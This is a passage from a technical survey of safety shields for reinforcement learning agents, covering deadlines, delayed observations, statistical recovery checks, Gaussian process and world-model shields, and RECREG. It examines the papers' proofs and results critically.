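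A service robot can wait at the crossing until the shield has finished, but waiting is risky if a transporter is approaching. In the sub-MDP, every vehicle moves when its turn comes, so the computed risks don't cover a robot that stands still. The designer would have to include waiting as an action or choose places where waiting is known to be safe. The other vehicles also keep moving while the robot waits, so the shield has to update its results before the robot sets off.

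*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) suggests letting a backup policy take over whenever a check takes too long for the agent to wait. The safety guarantee still holds, but late checks reduce the agent's progress. If every check were late, the car in the toy example would brake to a stop and never move again.

A shield can also block only the actions it hasn't finished checking. Könighofer and colleagues point out that the risks of different actions can be computed in parallel, so some results may be ready before others. With an absolute threshold, the shield can allow each action as soon as it finds that the risk is low enough. A relative threshold compares each action's risk with that of the safest action, so the shield generally has to finish checking all of them. An action with no risk always passes, so the shield can allow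 it without waiting for the other results. If no action has passed by the deadline, the agent still needs a safe place to wait or a backup policy.

A planner can also meet a deadline by limiting its work in advance. Banerjee and colleagues' planner examines a fixed number of possibilities and then stops, so its running time is proportional to that number. If it hasn't found a plan by then, the backup policy acts.

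Online shielding without a backup policy is therefore unsuitable for a system that has a strict deadline and can't wait safely, such as an aircraft in flight or a robot balancing on two legs. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge that it is also unsuitable if the agent has to make a decision at every step. There would be almost no time to compute between decisions, and the sub-MDP would branch so often that it became too large.

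### Checking the state the agent will be in

Even a check that finishes on time can be wrong if it starts from an outdated state. Suppose the car is moving at speed 4 and its distance reading of 12 is one step old, so its actual distance is now 8. Holding its speed would be safe at distance 12, so the shield allows it. The car then arrives at distance 4 with speed 4, where even full braking can't prevent a crash. If the shield had subtracted the 4 units the car had covered since the reading, it would have made the car brake.

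*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) extends offline shields to delays of this kind, which can come from collecting, processing or transmitting data. It adds the worst-case delay to the safety game, so the shield allows only actions that are safe in every state the system could have reached during the delay. This may make the shield more cautious, but it no longer depends on up-to-date observations.

A shield can handle the time taken by the check itself in a similar way. Kim and colleagues describe a digital shield that decides at fixed intervals and keeps the chosen controller in charge until the next decision. If the model is exact, the shield can use each interval to predict the system's state at the end of it and check the agent's next action from that state. This gives the shield a full interval for each check, but the agent has to propose its actions one interval early. If the check is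 late, the backup policy takes over from a state that the shield has already found to be recoverable. In a random environment, the shield can't predict a single state, so it has to prepare for every situation that might arise, as with the sub-MDP for the robot on its way to the next crossing.

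## Can recovery be certified when the motion is uncertain?

A backup check simulates one recovery, so it guarantees safety only if the real recovery goes the same way. If the car with unreliable brakes is at distance 6 with speed 4, full braking takes it to distances 3, 1 and 0, and a simulation with working brakes ends in a safe stop. But the car has no room to spare, so it crashes if the brakes fail on any of the four steps. With a 10% chance of failure per step, the probability of a crash is 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%.

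Adding random failures to the simulation doesn't help much if the shield still runs it only once, because that run succeeds 66% of the time. An error in the model causes the same problem as a disturbance, since a car that brakes slightly less than predicted also leaves the simulated path. The shield needs a bound on how far real runs can stray from the simulated one, and a check that runs within that bound would still be safe.

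### A planned path with a margin around it

Li and Bastani assume that the shield knows the equations of motion and the distribution of a random disturbance that acts at every step. In their robust version of model predictive shielding, the backup policy has three parts:

1. A planner computes a path of T steps from the current state to an equilibrium, ignoring disturbances.
2. A tracking controller compares the actual state with the path at each step and steers the system back towards it.
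3. Near the equilibrium, a linear-quadratic regulator takes over and keeps the system there.

The tracking controller stops small disturbances from building up. In the balancing-stick example, the lean doubles at every step, and so does any deviation from a planned lean. If each step adds a disturbance of at most w, the deviation can reach 1,023w after 10 steps without correction. If the robot has enough force to push back by 1.5 times the deviation, the deviation halves at each step before the next disturbance is added, and it never exceeds 2w.

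To check an action, the shield simulates the backup policy K times with random disturbances. For each step, it fits a box around the K deviations from the planned path. It allows the action if the planned state plus every deviation in the box is safe at each step and lies in the terminal safe set at the last step.

The boxes come from a limited number of runs, so a real run may still leave them. Li and Bastani prove that a box covers at least a share 1 − ε of all possible deviations, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

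K ≥ (n ln(2eK/n) + ln(4/δ))/ε²,

where n is the number of state variables. Here ε allows for unusual disturbances in the real run, and δ allows for an unrepresentative set of simulated runs. There are T + 1 boxes, so both errors can add up T + 1 times. If a state passes the check, the backup policy safely reaches the terminal set with probability at least 1 − (T + 1)ε. The check itself is right about this with probability at least 1 − (T + 1)δ.

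With four state variables, T = 20 and a total of 5% for each kind of error, the formula requires about 13 million simulations per check. The correct number is about twice that, because the proof uses n as the VC dimension of boxes (a measure of how flexibly they can fit data), while the standard value is 2n.

Li and Bastani therefore compute the boxes once, from a single starting state, and reuse them everywhere. They also estimate the terminal set from simulated runs without proving that the system stays in it. They acknowledge that these shortcuts break the guarantee. For the 1,500 runs used in their experiments, the formula gives an ε of about 15% per box at δ = 5%, so the total permitted error exceeds 100% for any path of six or more steps.

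The evidence for the practical version is therefore experimental. Li and Bastani tested it on a cart-pole and on two kinds of particle moving among obstacles, with 150 runs per task. The robust shield kept every run safe, while a shield that simulated a single recovery was only slightly safer than no shield. On the hardest task, a particle that steers like a car, the robust shield lowered the chance of reaching the goal by about 20%. With no failures in 150 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 2%, at 95% confidence.

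### Counting successful recoveries

Bastani, Li and Xu (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Statistical Model Predictive Shielding*, use repeated simulation instead of the boxes. Their shield simulates the agent's action followed by up to N steps of the backup policy K times, with new disturbances each time. It allows the action only if all K runs reach the terminal set safely.

If the true probability of failure is at least ε, all K runs succeed with probability at most (1 − ε)ᴷ. To keep this below δ, the shield needs

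K ≥ ln(1/δ)/ln(1/(1 − ε)).

For ε = δ = 5%, this takes 59 runs. The chance that the car at distance 6 with speed 4 would pass 59 simulated recoveries in a row is about 1 in 60 billion. Each run tests the whole recovery, so the result needs no factor of T + 1, and the number of runs doesn't depend on how many variables describe the state.

Bastani and colleagues compared the time per action on the cart-pole, estimating the times for the box method.

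| ε and δ | Boxes | Direct test |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.9 seconds | 0.15 seconds |
| 5% | 56.9 seconds | 0.39 seconds |
| 1% | 1,958 seconds | 3.03 seconds |

A check at a fixed ε limits only the risk of the current step. To limit the risk of an endless run, the shield can divide a total allowed risk among the steps, but the number of simulations needed per step then grows quickly. If ε and δ each total 5% over the run, the first step needs 114 simulations and the hundredth about 4 million. Bastani and colleagues expect practical versions to use a constant ε instead. At 5% per step, the permitted risks add up to 100% after 20 steps, so the proof gives no useful limit for their 200-step experiments.

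The shielded agents were nevertheless safe in all test runs, including runs with larger obstacles and added noise. But in about half of the runs on the original bicycle task, the shield switched control to the regulator and the bicycle went no further, probably because an obstacle blocked the way.

### A terminal set that withstands disturbances

A recovery is only useful if the system stays safe once it arrives. The 2021 method proves this for disturbances of limited size. Suppose the regulator shrinks any deviation from the equilibrium by a factor α < 1 in the linear approximation. Let Δ(r) be the most that the disturbance and the error of the approximation can add within distance r of the equilibrium. The system then never leaves this region if

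αr + Δ(r) ≤ r.

The disturbance contributes a fixed amount to Δ(r), but the approximation error grows with r². The region must therefore be large enough to absorb the disturbance and small enough for the approximation to be accurate, and for some systems no such region exists.

The regulator in the stick example halves the lean at each step, so α = 0.5. The stick's equations are linear, so Δ(r) is the largest disturbance w, and the condition becomes r ≥ 2w. The regulator has enough force only for leans up to 2/3, so a terminal set exists for disturbances up to 1/3.

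If disturbances have no upper limit, a large enough one will eventually push the stick out of any such region. Bastani and colleagues added Gaussian noise, which has no upper limit, to the modified cart-pole and bicycle tasks, so the proof doesn't strictly cover those experiments. They also tested a simulated cheetah and ant, but had to estimate the terminal set from samples because they lacked the equations of motion for these robots.

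### Predicting the spread without sampling

Both methods need a model of the motion and its disturbances. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli learn the motion from data while the agent trains. A Gaussian process predicts an unknown function and gives each prediction a variance, which is small near past observations and large far from them. The shield uses one Gaussian process for each state variable.

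Predicting the first step is easy, but the second prediction starts from an uncertain state, and the exact distribution of the resulting state has no simple formula. The shield uses moment matching to approximate this distribution with a Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance. It repeats this for N steps under a linear backup policy. At each step, it draws an ellipsoid around the predicted mean, sized to match the permitted risk ε_t. The agent may act if every ellipsoid lies in the safe set and the last one lies in the terminal set.

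A smaller permitted risk makes the ellipsoids larger but adds no computation. The direct test would need about 46,000 simulated runs for ε_t = 0.01% and δ = 1%.

A state is called ε-recoverable if one action of the agent, followed by the backup policy, safely reaches the terminal set within N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. The main theorem concludes that a state that passes the check is ε_t-recoverable, with probability at least 1 − δ, under three assumptions:

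- The real dynamics and the backup policy are Lipschitz continuous, so small changes in the state have limited effects.
- The Gaussian processes are well calibrated, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, the real states stay within a set multiple of the predicted uncertainty.
- The real distributions are so close to Gaussian that their skewness and other higher-order features don't matter.

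The theorem also assumes a backup policy that keeps the system in the terminal set, whatever the disturbances and sensor errors. In the experiments, Goodall and Belardinelli derived this policy from the simulator's own dynamics, even though the shield had to learn the motion for its checks.

### Why the recovery horizon drops out of the proof

The safety proof for the whole run adds up the step risks ε_t, and the sum doesn't include the recovery horizon N. For any N, passing the check means the coming recovery fails with probability at most ε_t. As with an exact model, a small N only makes the shield overrule the agent more often. Goodall and Belardinelli found that increasing N beyond a certain point made little difference.

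However, N still matters, because each ellipsoid is meant to contain the state at its own step with probability 1 − ε_t, and a safe recovery has to stay inside all of them. Li and Bastani multiply their error by T + 1 for this reason, but the Gaussian process theorem has no such factor. For a 200-step cart-pole run, Goodall and Belardinelli give a lower bound of 98% on the probability of safety, which corresponds to ε_t = 0.01%. (The paper states 0.001%, but that doesn't match its bounds.) With N = 20 there are 21 ellipsoids, and multiplying the risk by 21 lowers the bound to 58%. The real risk may be much smaller, because this multiplication counts a bad run once for every ellipsoid it leaves.

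The ellipsoids are also smaller than intended because their size comes from the formula for a single variable. The cart-pole has four variables, so an ellipsoid meant to contain 99.99% of outcomes contains only 99.2%. This is enough to enforce one limit, such as a maximum lean to the left, at the intended risk, but the risks of several limits add up.

### Results of the Gaussian process shield

The shield was tested on ten tasks, with five training runs each. By the end of training, there were no safety violations on any task. Some violations occurred earlier, because the Gaussian processes had too little data to be well calibrated.

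The table compares average returns on five tasks. Plain and dynamic model predictive shielding had an exact model and no noise, which made their problem easier. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which has no shield, had no model.

| Task | Gaussian process shield | Plain shield | Dynamic shield | CPO | Safe runs with CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, moving right | 30.7 | 43.2 | 65.1 | 152.0 | 98.0% |
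| Mountain car | 91.3 | 85.1 | 81.2 | −30.4 | 99.5% |
| One obstacle, harder position | 22.9 | −1.8 | 20.2 | 15.3 | 93.9% |
| Several obstacles | 15.5 | −1.1 | 11.3 | 8.6 | 92.4% |
| Hopper | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,005 | 97.6% |

All three shields were perfectly safe on these tasks. The Gaussian process shield had the highest return of the three, or tied for it, on seven of the ten tasks, but some of its leads were well within the variation between runs.

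We can learn little about the agent from the Hopper result, because the shield overruled the agent at every step. The robot earned one point per step for staying upright and never hopped forward. The terminal set was tiny compared with the range of states that hopping requires, so almost no state passed the check.

On the cart-pole, with 1,000 data points, a check with the new method took 0.75 seconds for N = 5, 1.65 seconds for N = 20 and 6.5 seconds for N = 100. Sampling 5,000 runs from the same kind of model took 6.9, 35.6 and 115.8 seconds, respectively. The new method is much faster than sampling, but still too slow for balancing a real pole.

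### When the uncertainty estimate is wrong

Running more simulations can't correct a wrong assumption about the disturbances. The car at distance 10 with speed 1 had a one in 100 billion chance of crashing because its brake failures were assumed to be independent. If a brake that fails once stays broken, the chance is 10%. Bastani and colleagues point out that their test still works when disturbances within a run are related, as long as the simulator draws whole sequences from the right distribution. In this example, that requires knowing that brake failures persist and building that into the simulator.

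Repeated one-step predictions have a similar weakness. The survey *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) points out that they neglect correlations between states more than one step apart. Suppose a model misjudges the car's movement by a typical amount σ at each step. Over 20 steps, independent errors add up to about 4.5σ because many cancel. If the road is icier than the model predicts the whole way, the errors are all in the same direction and add up to 20σ.

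Moment matching can also hide danger by replacing an irregular distribution with a Gaussian. For example, if a gust can push a robot to either side of a pillar, the real distribution of its position has two peaks, which a single Gaussian can't represent. *Safety Guarantees for Planning Based on Iterative Gaussian Processes* (2019) warns that such approximations tend to underestimate uncertainty.

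Goodall and Belardinelli tested whether their predicted distributions were Gaussian, using 5,000 samples per step, and concluded that they mostly were. On the cart-pole, 19 of the 22 steps they list passed, but on the obstacle tasks every step from the twelfth onwards failed. With so many samples, the test detects even small departures from a Gaussian, and the measured skewness was low. However, checking that risk stays within a limit of 0.01% depends on the rarest outcomes, where a small departure can matter.

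Another option is to measure the model's errors directly. Ambadkar, Chudiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adaptive Multi-Step Predictive Shielding*, fit a linear model and take its largest one-step error on held-out data. Their shield widens its safety margin at each predicted step to allow for this error. With two versions of the model, a simulated ant had 111 and 162 violations during training, compared with at least 1,221 for the other methods that completed the task. Some violations are to be expected, because the model's errors may be larger in states the agent has yet to visit. The shield updates both the model and the error estimate as new data arrive.

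The same problem affected a shield in *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (2026). A neural network predicted how likely a backup policy was to keep Hopper safe, and the backup policy took over whenever the prediction fell below 99%. In 100 test runs, the actual success rate was lower than 99%. The researchers think this is because the fast-running agent reached states unlike those in the network's training data.

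## How can a shield look ahead in a model it has learned?

Most of the shields so far start from a model that someone supplies, such as an emulator, equations of motion or a table of probabilities. The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* uses Gaussian processes to learn the motion from data, but *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* notes that these work poorly when many numbers describe the state. Even a colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels contains more than 12,000 numbers. An agent that sees only pictures can instead learn a world model, a set of neural networks that predict what will happen next, and the shield can use those predictions to look ahead.

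### How a world model works

The shields in this line of work use Dreamer, an algorithm by Danijar Hafner and colleagues. Its world model has three main parts:

- An encoder compresses the current picture and a running summary of the past into a short list of numbers, the latent state.
- A transition predictor takes a latent state and an action and predicts the next latent state, without access to the next picture.
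- Further networks estimate the reward from a latent state, and whether the game has ended.

Training adjusts the networks to reduce the difference between each prediction and the latent state that the encoder produces once the picture arrives. Starting from the current latent state, the trained model can predict the state that follows an action, then the state that follows another action from there, and so on. Dreamer trains its policy on such simulated sequences, which are usually only 15 steps long because prediction errors build up.

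A shield also needs a network that estimates whether a latent state is a violation. Someone still has to label real states as safe or unsafe during training, as with the Atari shield.

### The first latent shield

*Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* introduced this idea in 2021 under the name latent shielding. Before each move, the shield simulates up to 20 futures that begin with the agent's proposed action and then follow its policy with a little noise added. If the share of futures with a violation exceeds a threshold, the shield tries the other actions until it finds a safe future. If it finds none, the agent acts at random. The horizon was 2 steps in a grid world and 6 for a car that must stop at the edge of a cliff.

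If an untrained violation network classifies every state as unsafe, the shield keeps the agent from exploring, and the network never gets the data that would correct it. The researchers therefore phased the shield in gradually. In the grid world, it was off for the first 10 episodes, then on in every third episode, then in every second, and finally in every episode after the 30th. Agents trained with this schedule earned more reward over the first 100 episodes than agents shielded from the start.

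The table gives the number of violations during training, averaged over five runs. The last column is for an agent whose shield had the exact simulator.

| Environment | No shield | Learned model | Exact simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a fixed layout | 2,306 | 1,262 | 0 |
| Grid with varying layouts | 15,309 | 14,018 | 0 |
| Car at a cliff, controls stick 10% of the time | 90 | 58 | 24 |
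| Car at a cliff, controls stick 50% of the time | 158 | 92 | 80 |

On the grid with varying layouts, the learned shield prevented only 8% of the training violations. After training, the shielded agent had 4.5 violations per episode, compared with 33.7 for the unshielded agent. Most of the benefit came once the model had seen enough violations to predict them. The agent with the exact simulator never entered an unsafe cell, and its own world model predicted the grid less accurately. The paper suggests that unsafe states were hard for this model to represent because the agent had never visited one.

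### A learned backup policy and safety critics

In 2023, Goodall and Belardinelli developed the idea into approximate model-based shielding, which also learns a backup policy and a pair of safety critics. Dreamer trains the agent's own policy (the task policy) to maximise reward and the backup policy to minimise violations, using the same world model for both. The safety critics estimate the danger beyond the end of the simulation.

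The check works as follows, according to *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*:

1. From the current latent state, the shield simulates 512 futures of 15 steps. Each begins with the proposed action and continues with the task policy.
2. It adds up the predicted cost of each future, including the critics' estimate for its last state.
3. If enough of the futures are safe, the agent takes its action. Otherwise, the backup policy acts.

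This shield simulates what the agent would do next, whereas Bastani's checks whether the backup policy could still recover. The difference matters for a reckless agent, such as one that always accelerates. If the toy car starts parked at distance 15, this agent takes it to distances 14, 12, 9, 5 and 0, and into the wall on the sixth step. A shield that simulates the agent for six steps blocks even the first acceleration, so the car never moves, while one that checks six states with braking as the backup lets the car reach speed 3. With a horizon of only two steps, the shield that simulates the agent intervenes too late, at distance 5 and speed 4, when braking can no longer prevent a crash.

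Safety critics are meant to detect dead ends where the violation happens after the simulation ends. Suppose a robot moves on a grid with a conveyor belt that ends in a vat of acid. If the robot looks only two steps ahead, it steps onto the belt, and by the time the acid is within its horizon, it can't get off. A critic learns that being on the belt is unsafe because it leads to the acid. The shield can then avoid the belt without a longer simulation.

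In the Atari experiments, the critics were meant to extend the horizon from 15 steps to T = 30. A violation has cost C, and no costs are counted after it. A cost t steps after the first is multiplied by γᵗ. The shield classifies a future as unsafe if its total discounted cost is at least γ^(T−1)C, the discounted cost of a violation on step T. With γ = 0.997, this threshold is about 0.92C.

This works on the conveyor belt, where the violation is certain, but it can miss a violation that is only likely. Because a critic estimates an average, an accurate critic gives at most 0.5C if the agent has a 50% chance of a violation soon after step 15, and the future counts as safe. All 512 futures can pass this way. Beyond the simulated steps, the shield therefore reacts only to violations that are almost certain, even though its risk limit is supposed to be 10%. The shield also uses the lower of the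 two critics' estimates, which keeps it from being too cautious but makes it even more lenient.

### How many simulated futures are enough?

Leave the critics aside and suppose first that the model is exact. Let μ be the true probability that the next n steps are safe, and let the shield estimate it by the share of m simulated futures that are safe. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the probability that this estimate is wrong by ε or more to

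2e^(−2mε²).

To keep this below δ, the shield needs

m ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²).

For ε = 9% and δ = 1%, this gives 328 futures, whatever the horizon.

To allow for the error ε, the shield requires the estimate to be at least 1 − Δ + ε, where Δ is the permitted risk. With Δ = 10% and ε = 9%, at least 99% of the futures must be safe, so at most 5 of the 512 may contain a violation.

A learned model adds its own error. Suppose that in every state, the model's probability for any event at the next step is within α of the true one. (In technical terms, the total variation distance is at most α.) These errors can add up over n steps, so the predicted risk may be wrong by as much as nα. The paper requires α ≤ ε/n, then assigns half of ε to the model and half to sampling, which gives

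m ≥ 2 ln(2/δ)/ε².

However, the proof underestimates how much the model contributes to the prediction error. If every step has a true risk of ε/n and the model predicts no risk, the prediction for n steps is wrong by almost ε, not ε/2. The model has to be twice as accurate for the result to hold, with α ≤ ε/(2n).

The second formula requires 1,309 futures, more than the 512 used in the experiments. But the formula covers errors in both directions, and the shield only has to avoid overestimating safety. If the true risk is above 10% and the model contributes at most 4.5 percentage points of error, at least 5.5% of simulated futures fail on average. The chance that 5 or fewer of 512 fail is then below one in ten million.

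The weak point is therefore the model's accuracy, not the number of samples. With n = 30, the model's one-step probabilities must be within 0.15 percentage points of the true values in every state, and nobody can check this for a game that the agent sees as images. The paper calls its own, looser requirement quite strong and suggests that accuracy may only be needed in states that matter for safety. It also shows that Dreamer's training reduces an upper bound on this kind of error, but it doesn't show how small the error becomes.

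### Results on five Atari games

This shield ran throughout training, unlike the exact search of Giacobbe and colleagues, and the games had sticky actions at the common rate of 25%. Each agent played 10 million steps. The table compares plain Dreamer, Dreamer with the shield, and Dreamer with a Lagrangian penalty for violations that adjusts during training.

| Game | Violations, plain | Violations, penalty | Violations, shield | Best score, plain | Best score, shield |
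|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Assault* | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 | 14,738 | 44,467 |
| *Double Dunk* | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 | 24 | 24 |
| *Enduro* | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 | 2,369 | 2,367 |
| *Kung-Fu Master* | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 | 97,000 | 117,200 |
| *Seaquest* | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 | 4,860 | 145,550 |

The shield reduced violations in every game, by between 21% in *Enduro* and 97% in *Kung-Fu Master*. In *Enduro*, a racing game, two algorithms with neither a world model nor a shield had fewer violations than the shielded agent. The large reductions are unlikely to be due to chance alone, but each number comes from a single training run.

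The scores are less reliable. In *Seaquest*, a game in which the player steers a submarine to rescue divers, the shielded agent's best score was 30 times that of plain Dreamer. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* describes an earlier version of the experiment, in which the shield cut *Seaquest* violations from 15,697 to 4,889, but the best score fell from 11,400 to 7,040. The two experiments used different safety rules and different versions of Dreamer. In a later comparison with five runs per method, average scores were about 2,400 both with and without this shield.

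The task policy and the backup policy can also work against each other. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) describes a robot whose best route crosses a hazard. The task policy keeps driving towards the hazard, and the backup policy keeps taking over to brake. Returns varied widely until Goodall and Belardinelli added a penalty that gave the task policy some information about safety.

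### RECREG

RECREG, a later method by Goodall and Belardinelli, checks the backup policy instead of the task policy. It allows an action if the backup policy could then keep the risk below the current step's share of the risk budget.

RECREG enforces *regular* safety properties, which are those that a finite automaton can monitor. At each step, the automaton reads labels such as "diver on board" or "at the surface" and moves to one of a fixed number of states. If the history breaks the rule, it enters a state marked unsafe. For the rule "Return to the surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver," the automaton mainly counts steps, so it needs just over 30 states.

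The shield combines the automaton's state with the environment's. A grid of 225 cells and an automaton of 22 states give 4,950 combined states, but the agent only has to learn how it moves between the 225 cells, because the automaton's rules are known. Each real step can also train the policies for every automaton state at once, because the automaton's next state can be calculated from each of them.

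The backup policy learns to minimise the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. Costs are not discounted before the first violation, so a violation after 1,000 steps counts as much as one on the next step. The task policy learns to maximise reward, and rejected actions are given a value of zero.

RECREG has three modes, which differ in how the shield determines the risk:

- **Exact.** The designer supplies all the transition probabilities. A program computes the safest backup policy and the risk of every action before training begins.
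- **Model-based.** The agent counts how often each action leads to each next state, and uses these frequencies as its probabilities. The shield then computes the risk within H* steps, either exactly or by sampling.
- **Model-free.** The agent learns the risks directly, without estimating probabilities. For each number of remaining steps, a table stores the risk of every action. After each real step, the agent moves the entry towards 1 if a violation occurred, and otherwise towards the stored risk of the backup policy's next action with one step fewer remaining. The check is then a table lookup.

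All three convergence proofs assume that if an action's total risk reaches the limit, its risk within H* steps already does. This is a probabilistic version of a finite detection horizon.

### How much data the guarantee needs

In the model-based mode, the shield needs a bound on the error in its risk estimates. If the one-step probabilities are accurate to within ε'/H*, the errors over H* steps add up to at most ε'. The shield therefore allows an action only if its estimated risk is at most ε_t − ε', where ε_t is the permitted risk. If the shield calculates the estimate exactly from the model, no action with a true risk above ε_t can pass. If it uses sampling, the proof contains the same mistake as before about the model's share of the error, so the model must again be twice as accurate.

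To reach the accuracy of ε'/H*, the agent must visit every state and take every action there at least

O((H*/ε')² |S| log(|A||S|/δ))

times, where |S| is the number of states, |A| the number of actions and δ the permitted chance that the estimates are too inaccurate. The O means that the formula leaves out constant factors. Doubling the horizon or halving ε' requires four times as many visits. This is still an improvement on the 2023 result for small environments, where the number grew with |S|².

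The smallest test environment is a media-streaming task with 20 states and 2 actions. For the experiments' settings, a horizon of 5, ε' = 0.05% and δ = 0.01%, the formula in the proof requires about 5 billion visits to each of the 40 state-action pairs. A sharper calculation, which uses the fact that the buffer can gain or lose at most one packet per step, still requires about 700 million visits to each pair. The shield processed about 1,300 steps per second in this task, so even the lower number of visits would take most of a year.

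### Results in small environments

The experiments therefore test how well RECREG works with far less data than the theorem requires. The table shows the share of safe episodes at the end of training, averaged over ten runs.

| Environment | Required | Model-free | Model-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 96% | 96.1% | 98.5% |
| Bridge crossing | 95% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Bridge crossing, second version | 99% | 99.5% | 98.5% |
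| Colour world | 95% | 99.6% | 98.0% |
| Colour bomb | 95% | 99.6% | 99.3% |
| Larger colour bomb, rule 1 | 99% | 98.0% | 98.6% |
| Larger colour bomb, rule 2 | 99% | 97.8% | 96.7% |
| Larger colour bomb, rule 3 | 99% | 97.9% | 99.6% |
| Small Pac-Man | 99% | 89.4% | 98.4% |

Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that RECREG meets the requirement "in almost all cases". By the thresholds in their results, each mode misses it in four of the nine cases. Their description of the larger colour-bomb grid gives a threshold of 97.5% instead of 99%, which would reduce the misses to one for the model-free mode and three for the model-based mode. Some of the misses are small enough to be due to chance.

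The Pac-Man results show how much the agent's performance depends on knowing the probabilities. In this game, which has 8,124 states, the model-free agent usually found the food but met the ghost in more than 10% of episodes. The model-based agent was much safer, but its average return was only 0.06, where finding the food is worth 1. In exact mode, the agent had a return of 0.995 and was safe in 99.7% of episodes.

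The exact mode also had higher returns than ProbShield, an earlier shield by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, in all four environments where the paper compares them. On the larger colour-bomb grid, its return was 26.3, compared with 19.0 for ProbShield. ProbShield's separate budgets for each outcome make learning harder, but part of the difference may come from the learning algorithms, since ProbShield used PPO and RECREG used Q-learning. In media streaming, RECREG had a higher return but was safe in only 95.1% of episodes, slightly below the required 96%, while ProbShield was safe in 99.0%.

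### *Seaquest* with five runs per method

For larger problems, RECREG uses Dreamer's world model to simulate the proposed action followed by the backup policy. The researchers tested it on *Seaquest* with two separate rules. Under the first, the submarine may surface only with a diver on board, must not run out of oxygen and must not be hit. The second is the 30-step limit for bringing a diver to the surface.

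| Method | Violations per 10,000 steps, rule 1 | Score, rule 1 | Violations per 10,000 steps, rule 2 | Score, rule 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Dreamer | 5.3 | 2,440 | 17.9 | 2,440 |
| Dreamer with penalty | 9.8 | 706 | 1.9 | 580 |
| Approximate model-based shielding | 4.2 | 2,350 | 2.0 | 2,480 |
| RECREG | 4.4 | 3,140 | 2.5 | 2,700 |

RECREG had the highest average score under both rules, but the older shield had slightly fewer violations. RECREG's lead in score over the older shield is inconclusive under both rules because the standard errors are 300 to 500 points. Both shields made a large difference under rule 2 and a small one under rule 1, which mostly describes good play anyway. On three robot-navigation tasks, the two shields performed almost identically.

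The *Seaquest* shield allowed a 1% risk at every step instead of dividing a risk budget among the steps. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that choosing the step risk freely gives up the formal guarantee for the whole run.

### Before the model is accurate

The visit count covers every action in every state, including the dangerous ones. In the toy car example, the agent would have to accelerate repeatedly towards the wall from one unit away. A working shield blocks these actions, so the agent has to collect much of this data while the shield is still unreliable, or through random exploration by the backup policy, whose actions the shield doesn't check.

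The backup policy isn't reliable at this stage either. The proof that the run stays within its risk budget assumes that the backup policy is already safe enough from the starting state. In the convergence proof, the backup policy's table starts with a cost of zero for every action, so all actions look equally safe until violations occur.

The papers differ in how plainly they describe this period. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* calls visits to unsafe states during training "a necessary sacrifice" unless the model can be trained beforehand. The 2023 paper on approximate model-based shielding says that "there are few guarantees during early stage training" and suggests starting with recorded or expert data. The 2024 paper says that switching to the backup policy keeps the agent safe, provided the backup policy has converged.

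RECREG guarantees safety from the first step only in its exact mode, where the dynamics are known, although in its introduction it promises safety guarantees "even when the transition dynamics or structure are truly unknown". In the model-based mode, the guarantee begins after the required visits. For the model-free mode, RECREG proves in its appendix that the shield eventually stops making mistakes, but says that the shield "may be wrong at first" and gives no limit on how long this lasts.

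No learning algorithm can close this gap by itself. Suppose an agent must press one of two identical buttons, and one of them causes a violation. Before the first press, no data can distinguish them, so no shield can reduce the risk below 50%. If the agent may also wait, and the designer knows that waiting is safe, the shield can avoid all risk by always making the agent wait, but then the agent never learns which button is harmless.

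Early protection therefore has to rely on prior knowledge. The 2023 paper points out that a ready-made backup policy, such as braking, can replace the learned one. The shield also needs a way to determine when to switch to it. For the toy car, the shield can do this if it has the distance to the wall and is told that the speed can rise by at most 1 per step and that braking lowers it by 1. It can then prevent crashes from the first step, while the agent learns everything else about its task.

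## How far ahead should the shield look?

The horizon is the main number the designer of a bounded-lookahead shield has to choose, and raising it affects different shields differently. In plain lookahead with an exact model, a longer horizon catches more dead ends, so the shield blocks more actions. Once H reaches H* + 1, extra steps only add computing time. With a backup policy that ends in a terminal safe set, the agent is safe at any horizon, and a longer horizon lets the shield allow more actions because slower recoveries have time to finish. In the toy car example, longer lookahead lowered the car's worst crash speed, while a longer backup check raised its top speed.

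The table shows what happens as the horizon grows.

| Design | Safety | Agent's freedom | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain lookahead, exact model | improves until H = H* + 1 | shrinks until the same point | up to nᴴ paths |
| One backup simulation, exact model | guaranteed at every N | grows | proportional to N |
| Absolute limit on risk, known probabilities | later risks count too | shrinks | grows with the number of situations within reach |
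| Learned model | more distant dangers count, but predictions get worse | shrinks if the shield adds a margin for errors | more computing and more data |
| Planner that picks the replacement action | no change | no change, but better replacements | exponential for a thorough search |

### Risk depends on the horizon

In a random environment, the probability of a violation within H steps can only rise as H grows, so a limit on that probability means little unless the designer also fixes the horizon. Suppose a drone faces an unavoidable 1% risk at every step. With an absolute threshold of 5%, the safest action passes at H = 5, where its risk is 4.9%, but no action passes at H = 6, where the lowest risk is 5.9%.

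A relative threshold has the opposite problem. With δ = 0.5, it stops blocking any actions once the safest action carries a 50% risk, which happens for the drone at H = 69.

If the horizon is too short, the shield misses risk. In one of Goodall and Belardinelli's tasks, the agent must keep a media buffer from running empty. At each step, a packet leaves with probability 70%, and a new one arrives with probability 90% at the fast setting or 10% at the slow one. An episode lasts 40 steps, and the allowed probability of failure is 4%, or 0.1% per step if the designer divides the budget evenly.

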